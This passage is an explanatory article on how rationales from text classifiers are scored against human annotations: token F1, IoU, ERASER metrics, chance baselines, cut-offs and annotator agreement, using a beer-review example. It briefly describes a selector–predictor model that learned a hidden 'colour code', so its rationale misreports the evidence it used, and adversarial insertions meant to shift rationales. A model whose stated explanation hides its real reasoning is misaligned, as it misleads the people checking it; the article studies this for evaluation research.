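# Evaluation metrics for rationales in text models: does gold-rationale F1 detect changes in explanations?

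## What is a rationale, and what counts as a shift in one?

In natural language processing, a rationale is the part of a text given as the reason for a model's prediction. The task is usually classification, where a model takes in a document and outputs a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a product review. The rationale is the few words or sentences that should account for the label. It is otherwise hard to tell how a neural network arrived at a label, so a rationale gives a doctor or a loan officer something to check before acting on the prediction.

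Much of the research uses reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, whose users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) includes a short review of appearance, labelled positive: "dark-brown/black color with a huge tan head that gradually collapses ..." (The head is the foam, and lacing is the foam that clings to the glass as the beer goes down.) Yu and colleagues marked "huge tan head" and "thick lacing" as the evidence, only to illustrate the task, and most readers would probably mark something similar. Their own trained model selected "huge tan" and "thick lacing", while a trained model of the design introduced in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) selected only "dark-brown/black color".

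Researchers call the words that people marked the gold rationale, "gold" being the field's term for annotations that serve as the right answer. A computer stores any rationale as a token mask, a row of ones and zeros with one entry for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The share of ones is the rationale's sparsity, a slightly confusing name, since a higher figure means a longer rationale. Leaving out punctuation, the review has 13 words:

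| Who or what selected | Words | Mask | Sparsity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human marks | huge tan head; thick lacing | 0000 111 0000 11 | 38% |
| Lei and colleagues' design | dark-brown/black color | 11 00000000000 | 15% |
| Yu and colleagues' model | huge tan; thick lacing | 0000 11 00000 11 | 31% |

Gold rationales in real datasets are less precise than this. In the beer data, annotators labelled about 1,000 reviews sentence by sentence, so the gold rationale for appearance is every word of every sentence about appearance, useful or not. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gathered seven datasets with human-marked evidence into one benchmark. They point out that the marked evidence is generally enough to justify the label but may leave out other evidence that would also justify it. A model can therefore pick a good reason that no annotator marked.

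### Two ways to get a rationale from a model

Lei and colleagues split the model in two, and most extractive rationale models still follow their plan. A selector (they call it the generator) outputs, for each word, a probability of keeping it, and these probabilities yield a binary mask. A predictor (their encoder) then receives only the kept words and has to produce the rating from them. Nobody shows the model any human marks during training. Both parts learn together from a single cost, which adds the squared error of the predicted rating to a penalty on the mask:

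λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected neighbours)

The first term keeps rationales short and the second keeps the selected words together in phrases. In their beer experiments, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. At that setting, the penalty would be 11λ₁ for the human marks in the review above (five words, three switches) and 4λ₁ for the colour phrase (two words, one switch). Training would favour the longer rationale only if it lowered the prediction error by more than 7λ₁. Sparsity is largely the researcher's choice, made through λ₁ or a fixed quota of words, and it limits how much of a gold rationale a model can cover. Yu and colleagues kept the selector and predictor and added a third network that is trained to predict the label from the words left over, while the selector learns to leave out no words that would help it do so.

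A post-hoc explainer works on an ordinary classifier from outside, after the classifier has made its prediction. The simplest kind deletes one word at a time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, score each word by how far the probability of the predicted label falls when the word is deleted, which takes n + 1 queries for a text of n words. LIME, a very widely used explainer, deletes several randomly chosen words at once. As Burger, Chen and Le (2023) describe it in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, LIME runs the classifier on thousands of these altered copies, fits a simple model such as a logistic regression to the outputs, and uses that model's coefficients as the word scores. SHAP, the main alternative to LIME, uses a formula from cooperative game theory to average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other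 words.

All of these methods give every word a score, and turning those scores into a rationale requires a cut-off, commonly the top k per cent. *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) illustrates this with the question "What happens to people playing games?", whose words score 0.1, 1.4, −0.3, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. Keeping the top half gives "happens", "people" and "games". "Playing" scores only 0.1 less than "games", so a small change in those two scores would be enough to swap them. A rationale that comes from a cut-off can therefore change when the underlying scores have hardly moved.

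### Plausible, faithful, robust

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two of the things people want from a rationale. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led the model to its prediction. They warn that authors often conflate the two, and that this can do harm. For example, a judge who mistakes a convincing explanation of a recidivism score for the model's real reasoning may be worse off than a judge who sees no explanation.

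In the beer review, the predictor relied on text that an annotator would be unlikely to mark. "Dark-brown/black color" is a poor reason to call a beer's appearance good, but it was the only text the predictor received. Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector and predictor had learned a code. Most appearance reviews open with the colour, so the selector can divide the colour words into two groups and pass on one group for positive reviews and the other for negative ones. The code worked only moderately well, with 76.4% accuracy against 82.3% for a model that used the full text.

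DeYoung and colleagues describe models that pass only the selected snippets to the classifier as faithful by construction. The colour phrase is faithful in this narrow sense, because the predictor did rely on it. But the selector had access to the whole review, and the evidence it used to identify the review as positive (perhaps the huge head) does not appear in the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg would treat built-in faithfulness as a claim that still needs testing, and the colour code is a good reason to do so.

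The reverse failure is easy to construct. Suppose an engineer trains a separate highlighter on human marks and attaches it to the colour-code model. The highlighter selects "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", which matches the gold rationale exactly, but its selection has no connection with the model's prediction.

Explanations also differ in robustness. Burger and colleagues call an explanation stable if small changes to the input have correspondingly small effects on it. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, define explanation robustness as a model's ability to keep a consistent explanation under attack. A robust explanation can still be worthless. For example, a rule that highlights the first two words of every review would pick out "dark-brown/black color" here, and would still do so however much text an attacker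 added at the end, but a reader would learn nothing from it about the beer or the model.

### When a rationale shifts

A rationale shift is a change in which tokens a model selects as its rationale after the text is edited, counting only tokens present both before and after the edit. Suppose someone adds a meaningless string to the review, such as "yet coincidentally first as given", which Zhang and colleagues (2024) use. Before the edit, the model selected "huge tan" and "thick lacing"; afterwards, it selects "huge tan" and "given". The model dropped "thick lacing" even though the phrase was still in the review, so its rationale has shifted. Selecting "given" doesn't count towards the shift, because the model could not have selected that word before the edit.

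The restriction matters even more when an edit replaces words. If "huge" becomes "enormous", "huge" can no longer appear in the rationale, so we can't infer anything about the model from its absence. Burger and colleagues guard against this in their experiments by leaving the highest-ranked words of the original explanation unchanged and replacing less important ones.

Even with this restriction, the same observation, different words before and after, can have quite different causes.

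**The prediction changes too.** In an example from Zhang and colleagues (2024), adding the sentence "the tea looks horrible" to a beer review leads a model to select "tea", "smell" and "grain" and to get the review's sentiment wrong. A new rationale is expected here because there is a new decision to explain. Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore average their rationale scores only over texts whose predicted label stays the same after the attack, and Burger and colleagues reject any edit that changes the label. The effect of this filter varies between experiments. When Zhang and colleagues (2026) subjected texts to changes such as typos, deletions and paraphrases, the most important word for the classifier BERT changed in 47.5% of all cases and in 47.1% of cases with a constant label, so label changes explained almost none of the instability. A constant label is still a loose criterion, because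 a classifier's confidence in "positive" could drop from 95% to 55% without changing the label.

**The prediction stays the same and the reasons change.** Robustness research aims to detect this kind of shift. For example, a model might predict "positive" because of the foam before the edit and because of the colour after it. In an extractive model, the change is real in at least one respect, because the predictor has received different words. It is less clearly a fault, since the review offers two decent reasons, the head and the lacing, and a model can move from one to the other without getting worse. The case for calling it a fault rests on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If that holds, and the explanations for two similar inputs with similar outputs differ, at least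 one of them must misreport the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg present the assumption as one that existing tests rely on and leave its merits for later work.

**Only the explainer's random noise changes.** LIME builds its explanation from copies of the text with words deleted at random, so two runs on the same text and classifier can disagree. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran it 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts. For one post the same three words came up every time, but for a post from another pair of newsgroups the selection could vary between runs. *S-LIME* (2021) reports a similar test on a single case of breast cancer data, where LIME picked five features per run but only three appeared consistently in 100 runs. Burger and colleagues kept the text and classifier fixed, varied the number of copies between 1,000 and 7,000,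 and compared the explanations with those from the default of 5,000. They were on average 84% similar on the most stable of three datasets and 71.5% similar on film reviews. Some of the difference comes from the low end of the range, where LIME has too few copies to fit its simple model well, but an experimenter who edited a film review and saw a similar change could easily blame the edit.

Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a computer's "random" choices, makes a run repeatable, but it does not remove the noise from a before-and-after comparison, because changing the text also changes the damaged copies. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, fix their seeds and still warn that their SHAP-based stability score "inherits explainer noise". One remedy is to measure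 the noise by explaining the unchanged text several times, then count only changes that exceed it. Another is to avoid random draws, as Zhang and colleagues (2026) do with one-word deletions and deterministic model outputs. Extractive models need the same care if the experimenter samples the mask at test time instead of taking the selector's most probable choice.

### Why researchers turned to gold F1

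The obvious way to detect a shift is to compare the rationales before and after the edit. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) instead compared each of them with the gold rationale. They believe they were the first to measure how rationale models perform under attack. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of selected tokens that annotators also marked with the share of marked tokens that the model selected. They reasoned that a good selector should produce plausible rationales that added text does not disturb.

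Scoring rationales under attack by their F1 against human annotations had several advantages. The annotations already existed, and ERASER had made token-level F1 a standard metric for rationales, so researchers could compare results under attack with published results on clean text. Comparing the old and new masks directly would require padding one of them, because inserting a sentence makes the text longer, whereas the gold words stay the same as long as the insertion doesn't change the correct label. Chen and colleagues noted one limitation, which is that F1 against human annotations measures plausibility and not faithfulness.

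Zhang and colleagues (2024) adopted gold-rationale F1 to evaluate attacks designed to change the rationale but keep the prediction. They write that a fall in this score typically indicates fragile explanations. In their closing recommendations, however, they write that "Gold Rationale F1 (GR) may not accurately reflect rationale shifts" and call for better measures. Their paper includes one candidate, Rationale Shift F1, which compares the tokens selected before the attack with those selected after it. They intend it for cases where gold F1 stays constant, because Rationale Shift F1 falls if the selector moves from one set of tokens to another.

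Gold F1 may miss a shift in a rationale because it compares each rationale with the human annotations, not with the other rationale. The difference between their gold F1 scores therefore measures a change in plausibility. The remaining question is how far that change can stand in for a shift in the rationale, both arithmetically and in the experiments that have relied on it.

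## How is a rationale scored against human annotations?

Gold F1 depends on three counts: the number of tokens the model selected (r, for rationale), the number the annotators marked (g, for gold) and the number that appear in both sets (a, for agreement). Precision is a/r, the share of selected tokens that are gold. Recall is a/g, the share of gold tokens that the model selected. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower value, and it simplifies neatly:

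F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2a / (r + g)

In the beer review, g is 5 ("huge tan head" and "thick lacing"). Yu and colleagues' model selected all of these words except "head", so r and a are both 4. Precision is therefore 1, recall is 4/5 and F1 is 8/9, or 0.89. In the invented edit, the model selected "huge tan" and "given" instead, so r is 3 and a is 2. Gold F1 detects this particular shift, falling to 4/8, or 0.50.

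Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, uses the same three counts. It divides the shared tokens by all the tokens in either set:

IoU = a / (r + g − a)

The two beer rationales have IoUs of 4/5 (0.80) and 2/6 (0.33). Rearranging the definition gives r + g = a(1 + IoU)/IoU, and substituting this into the F1 formula gives the conversion:

F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

For the first rationale, that is 1.6/1.8, or 0.89 again. On a single text, IoU and F1 always put rationales in the same order, and F1 is higher except at 0 and 1, where they are equal. But F1 changes about twice as fast as IoU near 0 and about half as fast near 1, so a ten-point drop in one doesn't correspond to a ten-point drop in the other.

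The conversion also fails for averages. Suppose a model matches the gold rationale exactly on one review and misses it entirely on another. Its mean IoU and mean F1 are both 0.50, but converting the mean IoU would give 0.67. For a given mean IoU, the mean F1 can be anywhere from the mean IoU itself up to its converted value.

### The ERASER metrics

The seven datasets in the ERASER benchmark range from sentence pairs to full-text medical articles. DeYoung and colleagues proposed three measures of agreement with the human annotations, including the token F1 described above.

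The second measure, IOU F1, compares spans, which are unbroken runs of selected words. DeYoung and colleagues considered exact matching too harsh, because one extra token prevents a match but usually doesn't change the meaning, so they borrowed a looser test from computer vision. A predicted span counts as a match if its intersection over union (IOU) with some gold span, the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either, exceeds 0.5. F1 is then calculated from the number of matches. In the beer review, "huge tan" has an IOU of 2/3 with "huge tan head", and "thick lacing" matches exactly, so IOU F1 is 1 even though the model left out "head". A model that selected just "huge" and "head" would have an IOU F1 of 0, because each word covers only a third of the gold span, but a token F1 of 0.57.

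Token F1 and IOU F1 can diverge just as widely on real models. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues tested the selector–predictor design of Lei and colleagues with and without training on human annotations. The version trained without them scored higher on token F1 (0.322 against 0.285) but much lower on IOU F1 (0.012 against 0.124), presumably because it picked scattered words, many of them inside gold spans. The two measures agree much better when the model and the annotators work in units of the same size. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, a model that selected whole sentences scored 0.812 on token F1 and 0.835 on IOU F1.

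The third measure, for methods that score every word, is the area under the precision–recall curve, or AUPRC. The researcher lowers the cut-off one word at a time, records precision and recall at each step, and takes the area under the resulting curve. Suppose annotators had marked "people playing games" in the earlier question, "What happens to people playing games?" The words, from highest to lowest score, are "happens", "people", "games", "playing", "what" and "to". Precision is 1/2 when the cut-off reaches the first gold word, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. Averaging these three values, a common way to estimate the area, gives 0.64.

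DeYoung and colleagues computed AUPRC for word scores from three sources: attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to a network's summary of the text; gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word; and LIME. They also scored words at random as a baseline.

| Dataset | Task | Mean tokens per text | AUPRC, random scores | AUPRC, best method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
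| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not affect an outcome in a trial? | 4,761 | 0.014 | 0.506 (attention) |
| BoolQ | Yes/no question about a Wikipedia passage | 3,583 | 0.074 | 0.525 (attention) |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative? | 774 | 0.259 | 0.417 (attention) |
| FEVER | Do the sources support or refute a claim? | 327 | 0.244 | 0.291 (LIME) |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about a text correct? | 303 | 0.186 | 0.244 (attention) |
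| CoS-E | Multiple-choice question about common sense | 28 | 0.594 | 0.606 (attention) |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 16 | 0.357 | 0.513 (LIME) |

Scores on different datasets need to be compared with the random column. LIME scored 0.544 on CoS-E and 0.291 on FEVER, but it did worse than random scores on CoS-E and better than them on FEVER. In a long text, a random ordering has a precision of roughly the gold share at every cut-off, so the area is also close to the gold share. In short texts, the area is higher. With one gold word among three, the gold share is 0.33, but the average precision of a random ordering is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 0.61.

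### Sentences, tokens and averages

The same formulas work with sentences as the unit. Chen and colleagues computed gold F1 over sentences for FEVER, MultiRC and the question-answering dataset SQuAD, and over tokens for beer and hotel reviews. (SQuAD has no human rationales, so they used the sentence containing the correct answer as the gold one.)

The choice of unit can change the score considerably. Suppose annotators marked two sentences, one of 10 words and one of 30, and the model selects the 10-word sentence and an unmarked sentence of 20 words. At the sentence level, one of the two selections is correct and F1 is 0.50. At the word level, the overlap a is 10, the rationale length r is 30 and the gold length g is 40, so F1 is 0.29. Sentence scores are also coarse. With one gold sentence and one selected sentence, F1 can only be 0 or 1, so it can't change unless the model selects a different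 sentence.

A researcher can then combine scores across texts by computing F1 for each text and taking the mean, which gives every text the same weight. Another option is to add up a, r and g over the whole dataset and compute F1 once, which gives long rationales more weight. Suppose a model matches a five-word gold rationale exactly, then selects 45 words in a longer review, 9 of which are among that review's 45 gold words. The mean of the two F1 scores is (1 + 0.2)/2, or 0.60. The pooled F1 is 2 × 14/100, or 0.28.

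Papers usually call the pooled F1 "micro" and the mean over texts "macro". The open-source toolkit ferret implements both, with a reference to ERASER's code. *LIME-LLM* (2026) used a language model to mark rationales in SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences that had none. In a check of the prompt, the model scored a micro-F1 of 0.66 and a macro-F1 of 0.69. The micro-F1 follows from the reported precision of 0.58 and recall of 0.77. "Macro" is more ambiguous, because in classification it often means averaging over classes, here "rationale" and "not rationale", rather than over texts.

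### One name, several calculations

These scores are still standard. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) includes token F1, IOU F1 and AUPRC in a toolkit for comparing explainers. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls token F1 and IOU F1 the standard metrics for rationales. But papers that use the same metric names, and often cite the same source, do not always compute the same thing.

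Ko, Seong and colleagues (2022), in *ClaimDiff*, follow DeYoung and colleagues closely. They extract the phrases with which one news claim strengthens or weakens another, and count a phrase as a match above an IoU of 0.5. Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, also cite ERASER for their measure, but average the IoUs without a threshold. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, find the best-overlapping gold span for each predicted span, and the reverse, and average those IoUs into a precision and a recall. Muscato and colleagues, in their appendix, instead convert IoU with the formula above.

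Applied to the beer review, the four calculations give quite different results:

| Calculation | Used or printed by | "huge tan"; "thick lacing" | "huge"; "head" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain IoU | Heyen and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Best IoU for each span, then F1 | Brinner and Zarrieß | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| IoU converted to F1 | Muscato and colleagues (appendix) | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Spans matched above 0.5, then F1 | DeYoung and colleagues; Ko and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.00 |

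A paper's description of its metric isn't always reliable either. The main text of Muscato and colleagues describes IOU F1 with a threshold, but the formula in their appendix has no threshold and would make IOU F1 equal to token F1 on every text. Yet one of their hate-speech models has an IOU F1 of 0.539 and a token F1 of 0.651, and another has 0.120 and 0.411. If they averaged both scores over the same posts in the same way, the second model's scores also rule out plain IoU, because a mean token F1 of 0.411 requires a mean IoU of at least 0.26. They probably matched spans against a threshold, as the main text describes.

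Dhaini and colleagues describe a 50% threshold, but their reported IOU F1 scores seem to be plain IoUs. For all eight of their explainers, the score is between 7 and 10 per cent above the lowest mean IoU possible given the token F1. Plain IoUs would naturally produce such a regular pattern, but counts of matched spans probably wouldn't.

The most important discrepancy here is in how gold F1 is calculated. Chen and colleagues defined it as a true F1 score. Zhang and colleagues (2024) also call it F1, but the formula they print is IoU. For SPECTRA, a model that selects words within a fixed budget, they report a score of 38.56 (out of 100) on the beer data before an attack. On a single text, an IoU of 38.56 equals an F1 of about 55.7, but an average IoU of 38.56 over many reviews could correspond to a mean F1 anywhere from 38.56 to 55.7. Their code may also have computed F1, with only the printed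 formula wrong, in which case the number needs no conversion. Until someone checks the code, it isn't safe to compare their scores with those of Chen and colleagues.

### What would chance score?

A model that selects words at random will hit some gold ones. In a text of n tokens, r random selections include r × g/n gold tokens on average, so the expected F1 is:

2rg / (n(r + g))

If a text has 100 tokens, 20 of them gold, and 20 are selected at random, the expected overlap is 4 tokens and the expected F1 is 8/40, or 0.20. Whenever the random rationale is as long as the gold one, expected F1 equals the share of tokens that are gold. Selecting more tokens at random raises it. A model that selects the entire text doesn't distinguish between tokens at all, yet it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20, for an F1 of 40/120, or 0.33.

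In the test data of Zhang and colleagues (2024), the gold rationale covers 18.3% of the tokens in the beer reviews and 8.5% in the hotel reviews. If every review had exactly that share, the baselines would be as follows (the IoU of a random selection is approximate):

| | Gold share | Random, same length: F1 | Whole text: F1 | Random, same length: IoU | Whole text: IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
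| Example | 20% | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Beer | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Hotel | 8.5% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

So an F1 of 0.30 would be a poor result on the beer data, worse than highlighting everything, but a fairly good one on the hotel data. If the 38.56 is an F1, the model beat the baseline of highlighting the entire review by less than eight points, but if it is an IoU, the model scored more than twice as high as that baseline.

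Papers often leave these baselines out. Dhaini and colleagues compared eight explainers on film reviews and concluded that SHAP's explanations align closely with human intuition, because SHAP came first on all three agreement measures. Its token F1 was 0.316, but selecting every word would score about 0.33 if gold rationales make up 19.7% of the text, the share Zhang and colleagues report for the film reviews. The other seven explainers had AUPRCs between 0.245 and 0.256, about the same as the 0.259 DeYoung and colleagues got from random scores on the same dataset, though not necessarily with the same reviews and annotations. SHAP may well be the best of the eight, but these figures don't seem to show close alignment.

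The random baseline for a dataset can change with the annotations used. Brinner and Zarrieß also used the film reviews, but with the fuller set of annotations that DeYoung and colleagues collected for the test data. Their random rationales, matched in length to the gold rationales, had an F1 of 0.312, which implies that about 31% of the tokens were gold. The same explainer output could therefore get a different score on each set of annotations.

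### Where to cut a list of scores

For a post-hoc explainer, the researcher chooses r, the number of top-ranked words to keep. In the question about people playing games, F1 is 0 with the top word, 0.40 with the top two, 0.67 with three, 0.86 with four, 0.75 with five and 0.67 with six.

A common rule is to have the explainer select as many tokens as the average human rationale in the dataset contains, measured as a share of the input. DeYoung and colleagues introduced the rule for their tests of faithfulness. Heyen and colleagues applied it to agreement with human marks, using averages of 19% of the input in e-SNLI and 26% in CoS-E. The rule is reasonable on average but can be quite wrong for a particular text. In a 16-token sentence pair, 19% is three tokens. If annotators marked six tokens in that pair, the highest possible F1 is 2 × 3/(3 + 6), or 0.67.

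Brinner and Zarrieß report two versions of token F1 that set the cut-off differently. One sets it separately for each text, at the number of tokens its annotators marked. Precision, recall and F1 are then equal, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because this version requires knowing the gold length in advance, it measures the ranking rather than a rationale that a user would see. The other version averages F1 over 19 cut-offs, from the top 5% of tokens to the top 95%. No single cut-off can distort the result, but most of the 19 are far from the right length, which lowers the highest possible score and raises the lowest. If 31% of the tokens in every film review were gold, a perfect ranking would average about 0.67. On the film reviews, the gap between random scores and a model trained on human marks was 0.31 with the gold length (0.312 against 0.626) and 0.19 with the average (0.326 against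 0.514).

The cut-off can also make gold F1 change after an edit even when the explainer keeps the original words in the same order. Suppose a review has 100 words, 20 of them gold, and the top 20% includes 16 gold words, for an F1 of 0.80. Someone inserts 25 irrelevant words, and the explainer correctly ranks them all last, leaving the order of the original words unchanged. The top 20% is now 25 words, so five more of the original words enter the rationale. If none of the five is gold, F1 falls to 32/45, or 0.71. If four of them are, it rises to 40/45, or 0.89. Keeping a fixed number of words instead of a fixed share would have left both the rationale and its score unchanged.

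## How far do human annotators agree on the rationale?

Gold F1 treats the annotators' marks as correct. If another annotator would have marked different words, a small fall in the score could depend as much on the annotator as on the model. DeYoung and colleagues measured human agreement on six of the seven ERASER datasets by scoring people the way they score models, with token F1 against a reference rationale. For three datasets, the reference was the annotators' majority vote. For the other three, team members marked some texts themselves and compared their marks with the existing ones.

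| Dataset | Reference | Annotators per document | Documents | Cohen's kappa | Token F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | Majority vote | 3 | 199 | 0.618 | 0.617 ± 0.227 |
| CoS-E | Existing marks | 2 | 100 | 0.619 | 0.654 ± 0.317 |
| MultiRC | Existing marks | 2 | 99 | 0.728 | 0.749 ± 0.265 |
| Movie Reviews | Majority vote | 2 | 96 | 0.712 | 0.799 ± 0.138 |
| e-SNLI | Majority vote | 3 | 9,807 | 0.743 | 0.799 ± 0.130 |
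| FEVER | Existing marks | 2 | 24 | 0.854 | 0.871 ± 0.197 |

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. Two people who each mark a random 10% of the words will agree on 82% of them, nearly all of which neither person marked. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement and rescales the rest, so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

DeYoung and colleagues call the agreement high on every dataset. The averages are high, but the spreads (presumably standard deviations across documents) are large. A BoolQ passage one standard deviation below the mean has an F1 of 0.39. The FEVER average comes from 24 documents, so its standard error is about 0.04 and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.95. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends reporting confidence intervals.

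Agreement can also be much lower on harder tasks. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) personally instructed three annotators to mark the words in Wikipedia snippets that support or contradict a claim about the climate. The average kappa was 0.36. One claim, that the polar bear population has been growing, gave no place or period, so the annotators had to guess which snippets were relevant.

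### What the ceiling means for a model

Researchers often treat human agreement as a ceiling on model performance. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) hypothesizes that agreement between annotators on labels approximates the best score a classifier can reach. If the same holds for rationales, the best ERASER baseline on FEVER, with a token F1 of 0.812, would have little room to improve, while the best on BoolQ, with 0.134, would have a lot. Near the ceiling, a difference of a few points may only reflect how well a model imitates particular annotators.

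The ERASER figures are probably too high for this purpose, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. If three people each marked a random quarter of the words in a long text, their F1 would be about 0.25 with one another but about 0.54 with the majority.

The film reviews had only two annotators, and the "majority" seems to consist of the words that both of them marked. Each annotator's recall would then be 1 by construction. The reported recall is close to that, at 0.989, and a single review on which the two had no words in common would account for the difference. Precision against the shared words was 0.693, and the average F1 between the two annotators can't be higher than that, so their agreement with each other was 0.69 or less, not 0.80.

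*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) proposes a remedy, developed for emotion labels. It splits each text's annotators into two groups, builds the ceiling from one group's annotations and uses the other's for scoring.

Even a well-measured agreement score isn't a strict limit on a model's score. A model trained on many people's marks can learn what most people would mark and match the majority better than a typical annotator does.

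### Enough evidence, or all of it?

Some disagreement comes from the task itself. DeYoung and colleagues call a rationale sufficient if it is enough to justify the label, and comprehensive if it includes all the evidence for the label. An annotator who only has to justify a label can stop after one good phrase, even if the text contains more evidence. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) examines the separate question of whether a rationale that is enough for a person is also enough for a model.

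This matters when a model moves from one piece of evidence to another. Suppose an annotator of the beer review had marked only "huge tan head", and a model selects exactly those words before an edit and "thick lacing" after it. Its gold F1 falls from 1 to 0, although the new reason is about as good as the old one. If the annotator had marked both phrases, the scores would be 6/8 (0.75) before the edit and 4/7 (0.57) after it. Gold F1 would still fall, mostly because the new phrase is shorter, but by much less.

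DeYoung and colleagues collected comprehensive marks for part of the data, which gives an idea of how much the original annotators left out:

| Validation data | Original marks, share of text | Comprehensive marks, share of text | F1 for selecting all the comprehensive evidence, scored on original marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movie Reviews | 7.45% | 19.10% | 0.56 |
| Evidence Inference | 1.38% | 4.47% | 0.47 |

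The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the comprehensive marks include all the original ones. The comprehensive marks also cover fewer documents, so the samples differ. Not all of the increase is new evidence, because the second group of annotators evidently marked more context. In the film reviews, the number of marked passages rose from about 8 to 12 per review, and their average length rose from 6.6 to 12.8 tokens.

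*FEVER* allows a cleaner test. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) advised their annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. For 1% of the data, they also had experts search all of Wikipedia for every sentence of evidence, with no suggested time limit. Nearly all the sentences the ordinary annotators marked were also in the experts' evidence (95.42% precision), but they missed more than a quarter of the sentences the experts found (72.36% recall). Many of the worst cases were claims with abundant evidence, such as "Akshay Kumar is an actor", for which an expert added 34 sentences, most of them from lists of his films.

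Models found some of the evidence that annotators had missed. After a competition on the FEVER dataset, volunteers and organisers rechecked evidence that the competing systems had returned for 618 claims. They found 308 new sets of valid evidence for claims that annotators had already labelled as supported or refuted (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018, *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*). The rate of missed evidence across the whole dataset is probably lower, because the organisers favoured claims that many systems had got wrong.

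The competition's main score reduces the problem a little. The dataset lists alternative sets of evidence for a claim, and a system that predicts the right label needs to return only one complete set. A system can therefore switch between listed sets without lowering its score, but it gets no credit for an unlisted set.

### Instructions and annotators

How much people mark also depends on the instructions. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, gave crowd workers 100 film-review sentences under seven sets of instructions, with three workers per sentence. Workers marked 21% of the words on average when told to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the label, and 45% when shown examples with long phrases marked. Even if a rationale covering 21% of the words lay entirely inside one covering 45%, the F1 between them would be only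 2 × 21/(21 + 45), or 0.64.

The instructions also changed which explainer looked best. Integrated Gradients ranked first of five explainers on the short rationales, with agreement of 0.47 against 0.42 for a simpler gradient method. On the long rationales it ranked third, with 0.34 against 0.41.

Annotators agree more on which words to highlight when they start from the same explanation. In *LiTEx* (2025), two annotators received a written explanation for each of 201 sentence pairs from e-SNLI and highlighted the words that supported it. Their highlights had an average IoU of 0.889 with each other, but only 0.659 and 0.712 with the original e-SNLI highlights. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate-speech benchmark, reports that agreement rose after extra guidance sessions and a second round of marking. High agreement can therefore mean that the evidence is obvious, or just that the annotators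 have learned the same conventions.

Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, studied whether the choice of annotators matters. They analysed annotations from 744 people in six groups, one for each combination of two age bands and three ethnicities (Black, Latino and White). One person from each group labelled each text, taken from two sentiment datasets and CoS-E, and marked the words that supported the label. Since people who choose different labels will naturally mark different words, Jakobsen and colleagues compared rationales only where all six annotators chose the same label, which left between 152 and 209 texts per dataset.

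Annotators still disagreed on rationales. One question in CoS-E is where you would find people standing in a line outside, and the answer is a bus depot. Jakobsen and colleagues point out that one person might base this answer on "people standing" and another on "a line outside". Those two rationales have an F1 of 0. On the sentiment data, the rationales of younger Black annotators overlapped least with those of the other groups.

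Jakobsen and colleagues then compared the human rationales with those of 16 language models and found that the models matched older and White annotators best, mainly on the sentiment data. With one gradient-based explainer, the average gap in token F1 between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054. Changing the annotators could therefore shift the same model's score by about 0.05.

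It is less clear that the gap reflects different reasoning. The models' average token F1 was 0.29. People marked 30% to 33% of the words, and Jakobsen and colleagues set the length of the models' rationales to each group's average, so randomly selected words would have scored about the same. The chance score is also higher for a group that marks more words, so differences in rationale length may explain some of the gap.

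### One gold rationale from several annotators

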